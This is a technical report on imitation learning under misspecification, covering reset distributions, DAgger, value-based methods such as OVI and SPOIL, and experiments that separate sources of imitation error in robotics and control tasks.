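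Practising from states the learner cannot reach wastes time and can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot that cannot jump is learning basketball from a player who dunks. At the rim, pushing the ball down always scores and throwing it up never does. From the floor, throwing it up scores 80 per cent of the time and pushing it down never does. Practice at the rim is useless if the robot can sense its height, but harmful if it can't, because it then has to use the same move in both places. Pushing down earns more in training whenever more than 4/9 of the practice episodes start at the rim, so starting half of them there produces a robot that never scores in a real game.

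Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) show in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* how severe this can be even when the learner observes the true reward. In their task, each state has a hidden type: good, bad or distractor. Following a secret sequence of actions from a good state earns a reward of 1, but getting only the last action wrong earns 0. For distractors, these two rewards are reversed. Any earlier departure from the sequence leads to a bad state, where the average reward is 1/2 whatever the learner does. The learner cannot reach a distractor from the real starting point.

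A quarter of practice episodes start in good states, a quarter in distractors and half in bad states. The secret sequence then earns

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

on average, and so does every other sequence. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot work out which type of state it is in. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any deterministic algorithm that returns a member of the class can need exponentially many episodes, although the reset distribution covers the reachable states well. Without the distractors, a third of the episodes would start in good states and the rest in bad ones. The right last action would earn 2/3 on average and the wrong one 1/3, so a backward search could recover the sequence one decision at a time.

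But removing unreachable states is not always enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show that if the policy class lacks policy completeness, PSDP can need a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even when all the reset states come from policies in the class. In tasks with few hidden states, the learner can avoid this problem if it can also return to any state it has already seen. It can then try several actions from the same state and compare the results, which would distinguish a good state from a distractor.

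Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that practice should start from the states visited by π°, the best policy in the class under the worst-case reward. Nobody knows this policy in advance, since finding it is the aim of training. They therefore suggest adding data from a policy π_B that the learner can copy, even if π_B performs worse than the expert. For a robot, this data could be many mediocre demonstrations by a robot with the same body.

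How useful the extra data are depends on the coverage coefficient

C_B = max over s of d^{π°}(s) / d^{π_B}(s),

where d^π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s. If π° spends 10 per cent of its time in a corridor and π_B spends 5 per cent there, C_B is at least 2. If π_B never enters the corridor, C_B is infinite. With N pairs from the expert, M from π_B and K = ln(|Π||R|/δ), comparing the two cases of their finite-sample bound gives the condition

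C_B · (1 + √(K/(N + M))) < 1 + √(K/N).

For K = 20, 100 expert pairs and 10,000 extra pairs, C_B must be below about 1.39. With 100,000 expert pairs and 100,000 extra pairs, it must be below 1.004, so π_B must visit states almost exactly as often as π° does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses the same completeness error on both sides and so leaves out any benefit from practising in fewer unreachable states, which is the main reason to add the data.

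### Experiments with mazes and altered bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with two other inverse reinforcement learning methods that differ from it only in where practice starts. MM, a moment-matching method, always starts from the task's normal starting point. FILTER starts from the expert's states, which worked well in earlier tests where the learner could match the expert. They also trained two clones, one on the expert's data and one on that data plus some extra data. In the main experiments, the extra data came from the best copyable policy, and GUITAR started practice only from states in the extra data.

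| Task | Why the learner cannot copy the expert | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | A barrier blocks the expert's route | 10 | Of the interactive methods, only GUITAR solved the maze |
| AntMaze | The episode ends after 50 steps | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than FILTER |
| Ant and Humanoid | The learner's body differs from the expert's | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than MM |

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. The expert used the top corridor and earned a reward of 1. The barrier forced the learner to take the bottom corridor, where it could earn at most 0.9. The two routes share little more than the start and the goal, so most of FILTER's practice began in a corridor the learner could not use. With the time limit, the learner could not reach the second half of the maze, and GUITAR practised only from states in the first corridor. GUITAR's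 advantage was larger with the barrier, where the mismatch was greater.

The barrier experiment also needed knowledge of which differences from the expert are harmless, which was used to restrict the reward class. The reward function received only the robot's horizontal position, because a reward that depended on vertical position would have penalised the learner for using the bottom corridor at all.

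The third experiment used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The learner's Ant had leg parts 38 per cent larger than the expert's, and its hip and ankle joints moved through different ranges. The learner's Humanoid had a right thigh 50 per cent larger, among other changes. FILTER could not run, because placing the learner in the expert's recorded poses would have meant deforming its body. Both clones performed poorly across these settings.

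These comparisons show clearly that the starting states matter, because the interactive methods were otherwise the same. They are weaker evidence that GUITAR is a practical method, because an engineer who already has 100,000 state–action pairs from the best copyable policy could clone that policy instead. The experiments did not include a clone trained on those data alone, and the mixed clone had to fit two experts that behaved differently.

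Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also tested whether practice needs to cover all the states that a good policy visits. In a larger maze with no added mismatch, they started practice from demonstrations of fewer than 500 steps, from longer ones, or from all of them, with 10 seeds. The short demonstrations worked about as well as the full set, while the long ones failed. The short ones were concentrated nearer the goals, so the location of the starting states mattered more than how many of the expert's states they covered.

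Another experiment, on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid with 5 seeds, added data from a weaker policy. The learner had only 50, 600 and 100 expert pairs respectively, each less than one episode. The weaker policy was the expert with random actions mixed in, 25 per cent of the time for Ant and 5 per cent for the other two. The robot could not start from arbitrary states, so a policy cloned from the available data controlled it for a random number of steps before the learner took over.

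Inverse reinforcement learning improved as this clone became better at the task. On Humanoid, the clone was poor, and changing where practice started brought no visible benefit. But the expert had the same body and task as the learner, so these runs tested scarce and noisy data, not an expert that the learner cannot copy. No experiment combined such data with such an expert, although Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend the method for a robot that has mediocre demonstrations from its own body and excellent ones from a human.

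## Asking the expert about the learner's own states

A learner that practises alone can find out where its mistakes lead, but not what the expert would do there. If the expert is available during training, the learner can ask. If the learner cannot copy the expert, how much the answers help depends on what it uses them for.

### Adding up the cost of each decision

Suppose the learner makes the first h decisions of an episode and the expert makes the rest. For h = 0 the return is J(π_E), and for h = H it is J(π). Raising h by one changes who makes a single decision. The state at that decision is one the learner has reached by itself, and the expert finishes the episode either way. The return therefore falls by the worth of the expert's action minus the worth of the learner's, both with the expert in control afterwards. Adding up all H changes gives the performance difference lemma:

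J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E_{s∼d_h^π}[V^{π_E}(s) − Q^{π_E}(s, π)].

Here d_h^π is the distribution of states at decision h when the learner is in control, and Q^{π_E}(s, π) is the average of Q^{π_E}(s, a) over the learner's possible actions. The gap is the sum, over the states the learner visits, of what the expert's action would have gained over the learner's. The lemma is exact and holds for any policy class.

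In the sharp-bend example, the car that steers at 10 degrees slides into the ditch. It copies the expert until decision 20, so the earlier terms are zero. At the bend, the expert's action is worth 80 points more than the car's. No action earns anything in the ditch, so the later terms are also zero and the sum is 80. For the car that steers at 15 degrees, the only nonzero term is the one point lost at the kerb. Both cars depart from the expert's action at the bend, but the lemma weights each departure by the points it loses.

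### What DAgger guarantees

DAgger, which trains on the expert's labels for states the learner reaches, minimises disagreement with the expert and ignores these weights. Ross and colleagues link disagreement to return through a number u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each term in the lemma is at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states it visits, then

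J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ u·H·ε.

Theorists call a task recoverable if u is small. On a road with a wide verge, the expert can steer back at once, so u is 1 and the bound is 0.1 points for ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions. On a cliff road, where a mistake can lose all 100 points, the bound is 10 points. This equals the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, so labels on the learner's own states do not improve the worst-case guarantee when even the expert cannot recover.

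u depends on how well the expert, not the learner, recovers from a mistake. Suppose the learner drives a car onto the verge at decision 20 and cannot steer back, although the expert could at the next decision. A mistake loses only one point if the expert then takes over, so u is 1. But the learner stays on the verge and disagrees with the expert at all the remaining decisions, so ε is about 0.8 and the bound is about 80 points.

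Training for a low ε is awkward because every change to the policy also changes the states it visits. Ross and colleagues analyse DAgger's N rounds of labelling and retraining as online learning. Under their conditions, the average loss of the successive policies approaches the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Each policy's loss in its own round is its loss on the states it visits, so at least one of them must do nearly as well on its own states as that best single policy does on average. After a number of rounds of order uH, up to logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence satisfies

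J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ u·H·ε_N + a constant,

where ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy in Π achieves on all the states visited during training.

This version assumes unlimited drives in each round. With a fixed number of drives per round, the proof needs on the order of u²H² ln(1/δ) rounds, where δ is the probability of failure. The loss must also be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum), and a neural network's loss generally isn't.

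Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from small images of the screen, using a human expert's steering as the target. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes policies from different rounds, produced a policy that still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

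In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner was a linear classifier that saw only features of the screen. The Mario trained by behavioural cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. The Mario trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the expert labelled those states and it learned to get free. The learner almost certainly could not represent the planner, so this is evidence that DAgger can help under misspecification, but the experiment did not measure how much of the remaining shortfall came from the policy class.

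### How misspecification enters the guarantee

If Π contains a deterministic expert and the loss is zero for a perfect match, some policy matches every label and ε_N is zero. Otherwise ε_N can stay positive however many labels the expert gives. Behaviour cloning has a similar floor, the lowest loss in the class on the expert's states. DAgger's floor is the lowest loss on the learner's states, and the policy that reaches it may be a different one.

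On the expert's 1,000 frames, cloning selects the policy that brakes whenever the brake light is already on, because it makes 10 errors and the policy that brakes for pedestrians makes 20. When the selected policy drives, the light never comes on, so the car never brakes. Suppose the expert labels 1,000 frames of this drive and would have braked in 50 of them. Over both drives, the brake-light policy is now wrong in 60 frames and the pedestrian policy, at the same error rate as before, in 40. DAgger trains on both drives, so it switches to the pedestrian policy, even though the policy class is the same and still doesn't contain the expert.

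Measuring the loss on the learner's own states does not help at the ten junctions. Creeping still disagrees with every label, and driving through disagrees with one in ten, so DAgger with a loss that counts disagreements picks driving through, as cloning did. Here u is 1 and ε_N is 0.1, so the bound is one point plus the constant, and the actual gap is one point. A learner could discover that creeping does not lower its score only if it compared the values of actions.

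### Learning which answers are correct

A value-based method learns what actions are worth and derives a policy from that. The learner sees no rewards, so it starts from a set of candidate functions and uses the expert's actions to choose among them. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study this idea for tasks with one decision, such as answering a question that has many correct answers. They assume the true reward function belongs to a known class, but place no restriction on how the expert chooses among correct answers.

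Maximum likelihood can fail badly in this setting. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and there are two candidate reward functions. 101 answers are correct under the true one and 100 under the other, with only one answer in common. The expert always gives that shared answer. The learner's class has one policy for each candidate, which picks evenly among the answers that are correct under that candidate. Maximum likelihood selects the policy with 100 answers, because it gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. That policy is right 1 per cent of the time, however many demonstrations there are, while the other is always right.

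Maximum likelihood also fails with the class of all policies that give only correct answers under some candidate rule for which answers are correct. If one candidate accepts only "0", another accepts both "0" and "1", and the expert always answers "0", both candidates fit the data. Maximum likelihood may then select a policy that answers "1" to any question not in the data, even if only "0" is correct.

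Joshi and colleagues hedge between the candidates instead. Their learner works as follows when the expert is always correct:

1. It gives every candidate reward function the same weight.
2. For each question, it chooses the answer that candidates with the largest total weight accept.
3. It then sees the expert's answer and discards every candidate that rejects it.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

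The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so removing the candidates that accepted only the learner's answer in step 3 takes away at least as much weight as the doubling in step 4 adds. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function, but that weight can never exceed the starting total. With a million candidates, the learner can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which of its answers were wrong.

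For a fixed set of m demonstrations from an expert that is always correct, a version of this method has a shortfall of at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m,

where |R| is the number of candidates. For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, this is about 0.027. A softer update handles imperfect experts, but the shortfall then shrinks more slowly, like 1/√m in the worst case. The main obstacle is computation, because the learner stores a weight for every candidate. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a neural network.

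With more than one decision, knowing the reward is no longer enough. Viano and colleagues use an example with only two decisions to prove that a learner can know the reward function exactly, query an optimal expert and still need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. The learner knows which states are good, but not which actions lead to them.

### Using recordings to compare values

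Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, handle longer tasks without any queries. They use the performance difference lemma with the two policies exchanged, so that the gap is

the expert's average of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), summed over decisions.

The states and actions now come from the expert, so the recordings are enough to estimate this average for any candidate Q. The algorithm, SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning), repeats two updates. A critic picks the candidate Q that scores the expert's recorded actions furthest above the learner's. The learner then multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. SPOIL returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

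To guarantee a small gap, SPOIL needs a value class that contains Q^π for every policy π it may produce. The number of recorded state–action pairs it needs grows like 1/ε² in the permitted error ε if all these functions are weighted sums of known features, and like 1/ε⁴ in general. Moulin and colleagues do not require the policy class to contain the expert, but their condition on the value class restricts the environment. Viano and colleagues note that enlarging the value class may not satisfy this condition, because a larger class also produces more policies whose values it must contain.

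The original form of the lemma uses only the expert's value function. A learner therefore needs to represent just one function, but it needs the expert's actions in the states the learner visits.

### The OVI algorithm

OVI, short for On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning, is the algorithm that Viano and colleagues build on this observation. It assumes that the value class contains Q^{π_E} and works forwards from the first decision. At decision h it does the following:

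1. The learner runs the rules it has already fixed for decisions 1 to h − 1, many times over, and stops in the states they lead to.
2. The expert gives one action for each of these states.
3. The learner starts with a rule that gives every action the same probability.
4. A critic finds the value function in the class that scores the expert's actions furthest above the current rule's actions, on average over the collected states.
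5. The learner multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), using the critic's function, and rescales.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat K times with the same states and answers. The average of the K rules becomes the rule for decision h.

The true value function is unknown, so the critic selects the candidate under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. If the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate, it also does so under the true one. The order of learning matters because the states at decision h depend only on earlier rules. Those rules are already fixed, so the learner can improve the current rule without changing the states it trains on.

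For a total reward between 0 and 1, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of expert queries of order

H⁵ ln|A| ln(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. |A| is the number of actions and |Q| the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class does not appear, and the learner needs no separate policy class at all, because its rules come from the value functions.

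With 100 decisions, 4 actions, a million value functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Cloning reaches a similar accuracy with about 4,000 demonstrations if a class of a million policies contains the expert. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and needs on the order of H³ ln(|Q|/δ)/ε² queries, about 1.7 billion here, but the learner still has to run on the order of H⁵/ε⁴ episodes. Another variant reduces both counts to order 1/ε², but it has to list the value functions one by one, which is impossible for neural networks. These figures are too large to guide practice, but they show which quantities matter and that the requirements grow with a much higher power of the horizon when the learner avoids modelling the expert's policy.

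### When values are simpler than policies

An expert's value function can be much simpler than its policy if the expert's choices depend on details that do not affect the return. Viano and colleagues construct a task in which the learner sees n binary digits at the first decision and has three actions. Two are safe and have the same value, and the third earns nothing. The expert chooses between the safe actions using a complicated rule that depends on all n digits.

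Any policy class that includes every such expert must contain at least 2^(2ⁿ − n − 1) policies, or 2^1013 for n = 10. But all these experts have the same value function, and a class with two parameters contains it.

The comparison is about whether a policy class can represent the expert exactly, not how hard the task is. At the second decision, the expert always takes an action worth half a point, although another is worth a full point. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that always takes the first action is optimal in every version of the task. If a class contained only that policy, the policy would earn 1 against the expert's 0.5, so the class's misspecification error, measured in return, would be −0.5 even though it does not contain the expert.

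If the expert is optimal, any policy class containing it can be turned into a value class of at most the same size, so values are never harder to represent than policies. For each policy, the new class has a function that gives full value to every action the policy might take and zero to the others. These functions need not equal the true values, but OVI still works with them. The functions fail when the expert is imperfect. Suppose that at every decision an expert takes the right action 90 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The function gives both actions full value, so the learner chooses evenly between them and scores 0.4 points per decision less than the expert.

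### Why recordings are not enough

Queries are necessary if the learner can represent only the expert's value function. One example is a task with two decisions, where the first leads to a left or a right room. In each room one action earns a point, and the expert knows which, so each room is worth one point to it. The expert always goes left. The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which action earns the point in the right room.

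The recordings never show the right room, so they cannot distinguish the candidates. An algorithm that derives its policy from values gives both first actions the same probability, because they have equal value under every candidate. The resulting policy enters the right room half the time and can be wrong there half the time, for an average loss of 0.25. Viano and colleagues prove that any offline method of this kind can lose at least this much, even with unlimited demonstrations. When they ran SPOIL 500 times on their version of the task, its average gap stayed constant as the data grew, while OVI's fell to zero. Asking the expert once what to do in the right room is enough to distinguish the candidates.

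Cloning would avoid the problem here by always going left. But if the expert's choice differs across many starting states, cloning has to learn each choice separately. Viano and colleagues prove that offline algorithms therefore need at least on the order of |S|/ε demonstrations for |S| states, even with two decisions and two candidate value functions. With 1,000 states and a permitted error ε of 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 demonstrations.

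This table shows which representations are enough when an episode has more than one decision and the learner does not know the dynamics. "Yes" means the amount of data needed grows at most polynomially with the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size. The third row adds SPOIL's condition to the comparison by Viano and colleagues.

| What the learner's class contains | Recordings only | Queries on the learner's own states |
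|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The value function of every policy the learner may produce | Yes, with SPOIL | Yes, with a variant of OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

The variant in the third row trains on a mixture of the expert's and the learner's states. It succeeds if the condition in either the second or the third row holds, even if the engineer doesn't know which. Offline learning from the expert's values is also possible if an optimal expert visits, often enough, every state the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

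Foster and colleagues had already shown that cloning need not compound errors when the policy class contains the expert, which weakened the older argument for querying the expert. The second row shows a different reason to query, which is that it reduces what the learner has to represent.

### Experiments with small networks

Viano and colleagues tested this on four standard Gymnasium tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum). Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. In CartPole, which has four inputs and two actions, such a network has about 4,600 parameters at width 64 and 22 at width 2.

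The offline methods, cloning and SPOIL, received 10 expert trajectories. The interactive methods, DAgger and OVI, had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's trajectories. Each setting was run with 50 random seeds.

| Method | Learns from | Width 64 | Narrower networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recorded actions | Performed well on all four tasks | Got worse |
| DAgger | Actions on the learner's states | Performed well on all four tasks | Got worse |
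| SPOIL | Values, from recordings | Matched the expert on CartPole and Acrobot | Generally got worse faster than OVI |
| OVI | Values, with actions on the learner's states | Performed well | Best overall, and still good at width 2 |

The reasons seem to differ between tasks. On CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods clearly beat the two that copy actions. On LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods did best. OVI is both value-based and interactive, which would explain why it did well throughout.

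These results fit the theory but do not test its assumption directly. Width is only a proxy for misspecification, and nobody checked whether a network of width 2 could represent the expert's value function. The version of OVI tested also differed from the one in the theorem. It trained one policy for all decisions, approximated the policy update with a neural network and added expert trajectories to the learner's own. Viano and colleagues tuned every method at width 64 and kept those settings for narrower networks, so some of the decline could come from unsuitable settings.

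Another experiment compared OVI's and DAgger's policies with the expert's in an artificial task with many equally good policies. OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, but the total variation distance between OVI's trajectories and the expert's did not shrink. DAgger's distance fell, but DAgger needed far more data to reach the same return because it was also learning the expert's arbitrary choices. A large trajectory distance therefore does not indicate poor performance for a value-based learner.

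### Is this consistent with the lower bound?

The lower bound of Jia and colleagues holds even for a learner that can query the expert's values, but it does not rule out such a result. The expert's value function in their task contains the correct action for each of about 2^H final states. A class that covers every possibility has at least 2^(2^H) functions, so ln|Q| is of order 2^H and OVI's bound is exponential too. A small class containing the true value function would already reveal nearly all the correct final actions, and the learner could earn the point by acting on them, without searching for the secret sequence.

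OVI thus helps when the expert's policy is complicated but its values are simple, whereas both are complicated in the task of Jia and colleagues. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a barrier for learners that fix one decision at a time, but it does not apply to OVI either, because it concerns trajectory distance and OVI is only meant to match the expert's return.

### Whole answers and single tokens

For a language model, the dynamics are known, so a whole answer can be treated as one action and the method of Joshi and colleagues applies. But that method has to find the answer with the most weight, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. OVI replaces this search with 100 choices of the next token.

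In exchange, the model has to represent how much each partial answer is worth to the expert, not just whether a finished answer is correct. Developers already train similar models, called process reward models, to score the intermediate steps of a solution. On-policy distillation already provides the expert queries that OVI also needs. Viano and colleagues leave open whether OVI works for language models in practice.

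### What asking the expert costs

Unlike a teacher model, a human expert cannot answer a large number of queries, and may struggle to name the right action in an unfamiliar situation without being in control. If the expert's answers contain errors, the learner needs a method that allows for them, such as NAIL.

The higher power of the horizon may be unnecessary. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based imitation can approach the nearly horizon-free bounds that cloning achieves when its policy class contains the expert. OVI learns a separate rule for each decision, so its memory and computing time grow with the length of the task.

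The least understood problem arises when the value class does not contain the expert's value function. Viano and colleagues have no theory for this case, yet a missing sensor can easily cause it. At the ten junctions, the value of driving through depends on the signal, so a learner that cannot read the signals can represent neither the expert's value function nor its policy.

OVI's behaviour at the junctions then depends on the other candidates. If one of them rewards only driving through, the critic can choose it whenever the learner creeps, because the expert drives through nine times out of ten. That pushes the learner back towards driving through. This does not happen if every candidate gives creeping at least as high a value as driving through, but to choose such candidates the engineer has to know in advance that creeping is harmless.

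## Telling the errors apart by experiment

An engineer can measure the returns of the expert and the clone, but not those of the policies in between, such as the best policy in the class or the one that would score best on the objective with unlimited demonstrations. However, each part of the gap responds more to some changes in training than to others, so the engineer can change one thing, measure the clone's return again and infer which part changed.

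### Changing one thing at a time

The tests in this table, and the ways of reading them, are this report's own.

| Change | If the gap shrinks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer, lower the learning rate or try new seeds | Optimisation error was part of it | More of the same search will not help, but a different search might |
| Add demonstrations from the same expert | Finite-sample error was part of it | Data is not the limit for this network, or the new demonstrations repeat the old ones |
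| Enlarge the network, memory or sensors | Misspecification was part of it, or the larger network is easier to train | The class is not the limit, or the larger class needs more data |
| Clone a policy that the class certainly contains | Misspecification and objective mismatch explain most of the difference | Search and data explain most of the original gap |

Every comparison needs enough trials. When two policies have success rates near 50 per cent, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 20 trials per policy, and 5 points with 200.

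**Optimisation error.** If training runs with different seeds reach the same loss but their policies get different returns, the cause may be gradient noise that feedback amplifies, as in the Walker2d experiments. If the returns are similar, an unlucky seed is probably not the cause, but the runs may share a fault such as a poor learning rate. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures optimisation error relative to the lowest training loss that any network in the class can reach. Nobody knows that minimum for a large network. Finding a network in the class with a lower training loss proves that training did not reach the minimum, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it did.

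Engineers tend to fix the number of passes over the data, so adding demonstrations usually adds gradient updates as well. A fair comparison uses the same number of updates for the small and large datasets. Adding demonstrations from a second person also changes the expert, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of dataset size.

**Capacity.** A larger policy class needs more data, so extra capacity can look useless when demonstrations are scarce. Training settings that suit one network size may also fail at another. This was a weakness of the experiment that narrowed OVI's networks.

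**A copyable expert.** The clone can itself serve as an expert that the policy class can represent. Suppose the original expert earns 100 and the clone earns 70. The engineer records as many episodes of the clone as there were of the expert and trains a fresh network of the same design on them. If this second clone earns 65, finite data and imperfect optimisation account for a loss of about 5 points when the target is representable. Most of the original 30-point gap then probably comes from misspecification and objective mismatch. The test may understate optimisation error, because gradient descent has already found the first clone and can probably find it again.

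Separating misspecification from objective mismatch requires the true reward. If the expert scores 100 and reinforcement learning improves the clone from 70 to 90 without changing the network or its inputs, then the policy class contains a policy that scores at least 90, and misspecification accounts for at most 10 points of the gap. If reinforcement learning doesn't improve the clone, the class may still contain a better policy that the search failed to find.

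Testing one change at a time can also miss causes that act together. Suppose ten times the data shrinks a gap of 30 points to 28, a larger network shrinks it to 29, and both together shrink it to 12. Tested separately, neither change looks worthwhile. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, split a robot policy's imitation error into parts for the choice of data, the representation, the learning algorithm and the states the policy meets in use. The parts add up exactly to the total error, but they point out that the order of the parts is a convention and that interactions can change the size of each. The algorithm part also combines finite-sample and optimisation error.

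### Changing the expert to test an explanation

Robot policies that use action chunking often do best when they execute a fairly long chunk of actions before taking a new observation. The usual explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a rival explanation based on misspecification. A human demonstrator remembers how long a pause has lasted, but a typical policy sees only the last one or two camera frames, so it may pause forever. Executing a long chunk carries the policy through the pause to the next movement.

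In Zeng and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. The policy always predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. They compared a human expert with two scripts. The first script chose its actions using only the information in two frames. The second added hidden pauses, repeated alignment movements and secret offsets to the first.

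| Expert | Frames the policy sees | Actions per look that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 6 |
| Script without memory | 2 | 1 |
| Script with hidden pauses and repeats | 2 | An intermediate number |
| Human | 16 or 20 | 1 or 2 |

The second script differs from the first only in the added behaviour, so comparing the two gives more convincing evidence than comparing a human with a program. One action per look also worked better in three other simulated tasks when the expert had no memory.

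Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, taking four actions per observation worked best, so compounding error mattered when data was scarce. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the results shifted only slightly in favour of shorter chunks.

They also used HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which a person decides where the expert should take over. They marked a moment in each failed episode, reset the simulator to it and recorded the expert's correction from there. Three rounds added 40 corrections each to the original 200 demonstrations. The preferred chunk length became slightly shorter for the memoryless script and did not noticeably change for the other script. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but the robot still lined up the leg repeatedly without picking it up. The expert giving the corrections had the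 same hidden memory, so a two-frame policy could not learn from them when to stop.

This is good evidence that missing memory matters more than compounding error in that task, but the direct comparison covers one task and a modest number of corrections. In an earlier experiment on a tool-hanging task, long chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner in that experiment had too little data, or that discarding the expert's failed attempts, about 30 per cent of the total, made the remaining demonstrations depend on history.

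Policies with longer memory also needed more data. When trained on 200 demonstrations from the script with hidden pauses, they still did poorly if they carried out fewer than four actions per look. With 1,000 demonstrations, they reached 93.2 per cent success while carrying out fewer than four actions per look, against 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy. An engineer who tested longer memory only on the smaller dataset could have wrongly concluded that short memory was not the problem.

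### Reading a flat data curve

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned an expert policy for Klask, a table-top game in which two players steer pegs with magnets to knock a ball into a goal. The expert was trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. The clones learned from 80,000 to 5 million recorded steps, with five seeds at each dataset size.

| Recorded steps | Variation in the expert's actions that the clone predicts | Shortfall in goal difference per episode |
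|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 44% | About 0.015 |
| 250,000 | 57% | About 0.015 |
| 1 million | 62% | About 0.015 |
| 5 million | 67% | About 0.015 |

Sohm and colleagues interpret the flat result as a sign of covariate shift rather than scarce data. Other observations support this interpretation. A clone of human players drifted to the edges of the board, where the humans had not played. On the physical robot, the clone trained on 5 million steps touched the ball 31 per cent less often than the expert and was slower to regain it.

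But the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The clone was a small network with two layers of 64 units and about 5,000 parameters. Even when trained on the most data, it left a third of the variation in the expert's actions unexplained. The network may be too small, or the expert may act partly at random. Sohm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the test with other architectures or training settings.

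The expert and the clone also had different action limits. The expert could not command more than 0.2 metres per second in either direction, and 16.6 per cent of its commands were exactly at that limit. The clone had no such limit, and 4.1 per cent of its commands exceeded 0.2 metres per second. A smooth probability distribution over speeds cannot reproduce the concentration of commands at a single value, so the expert may lie outside the clone's policy class however large the network is. The training loss also rewarded randomness in the clone's actions, which can create objective mismatch.

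The score may be too noisy to show a change in the gap. A shortfall of 0.015 is one goal in about 67 episodes. If each side scores in roughly one episode in ten, as in the study's other matches, the average goal difference over five seeds of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.006. The difference between two dataset sizes then has a standard error of about 0.009, so this test could easily miss a halving of the gap, which is a change of 0.0075.

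Simple tests could separate these explanations. The expert is a program, so it can label the states the clone visits. If covariate shift is the cause, training on these labels with DAgger should close much of the gap. Training a wider network with the same action limit as the expert would test for misspecification. Training a second network of the clone's architecture to imitate the clone would show whether the plateau remains when the policy class contains the expert.

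### Varying network size and data together

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five network sizes on five amounts of data in a simulated kitchen with 23 tasks. They used two seeds for each combination and tested the resulting 50 policies in about 350,000 episodes. The action error measures how far a policy's predicted actions are from the expert's in held-out demonstrations. The table averages the two seeds for three of the sizes.

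| Demonstrations per task | Measure | 44 million parameters | 219 million | 1.49 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Action error | 0.206 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| 50 | Success | 16.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 300 | Action error | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.144 |
| 300 | Success | 41.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| 2,900 | Action error | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 2,900 | Success | 54.6% | 60.3% | 59.5% |

More data helped at every size, so finite-sample error was a large part of the gap. Going from 44 to 219 million parameters reduced the action error by 5 per cent with 50 demonstrations and by 23 per cent with 2,900, but success rose by about 6 points in both cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data limited what larger networks could gain, because the simulator produces new demonstrations by transforming a fixed set of human ones. The 2,900 demonstrations would then contain much less new information than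 2,900 separate human performances.

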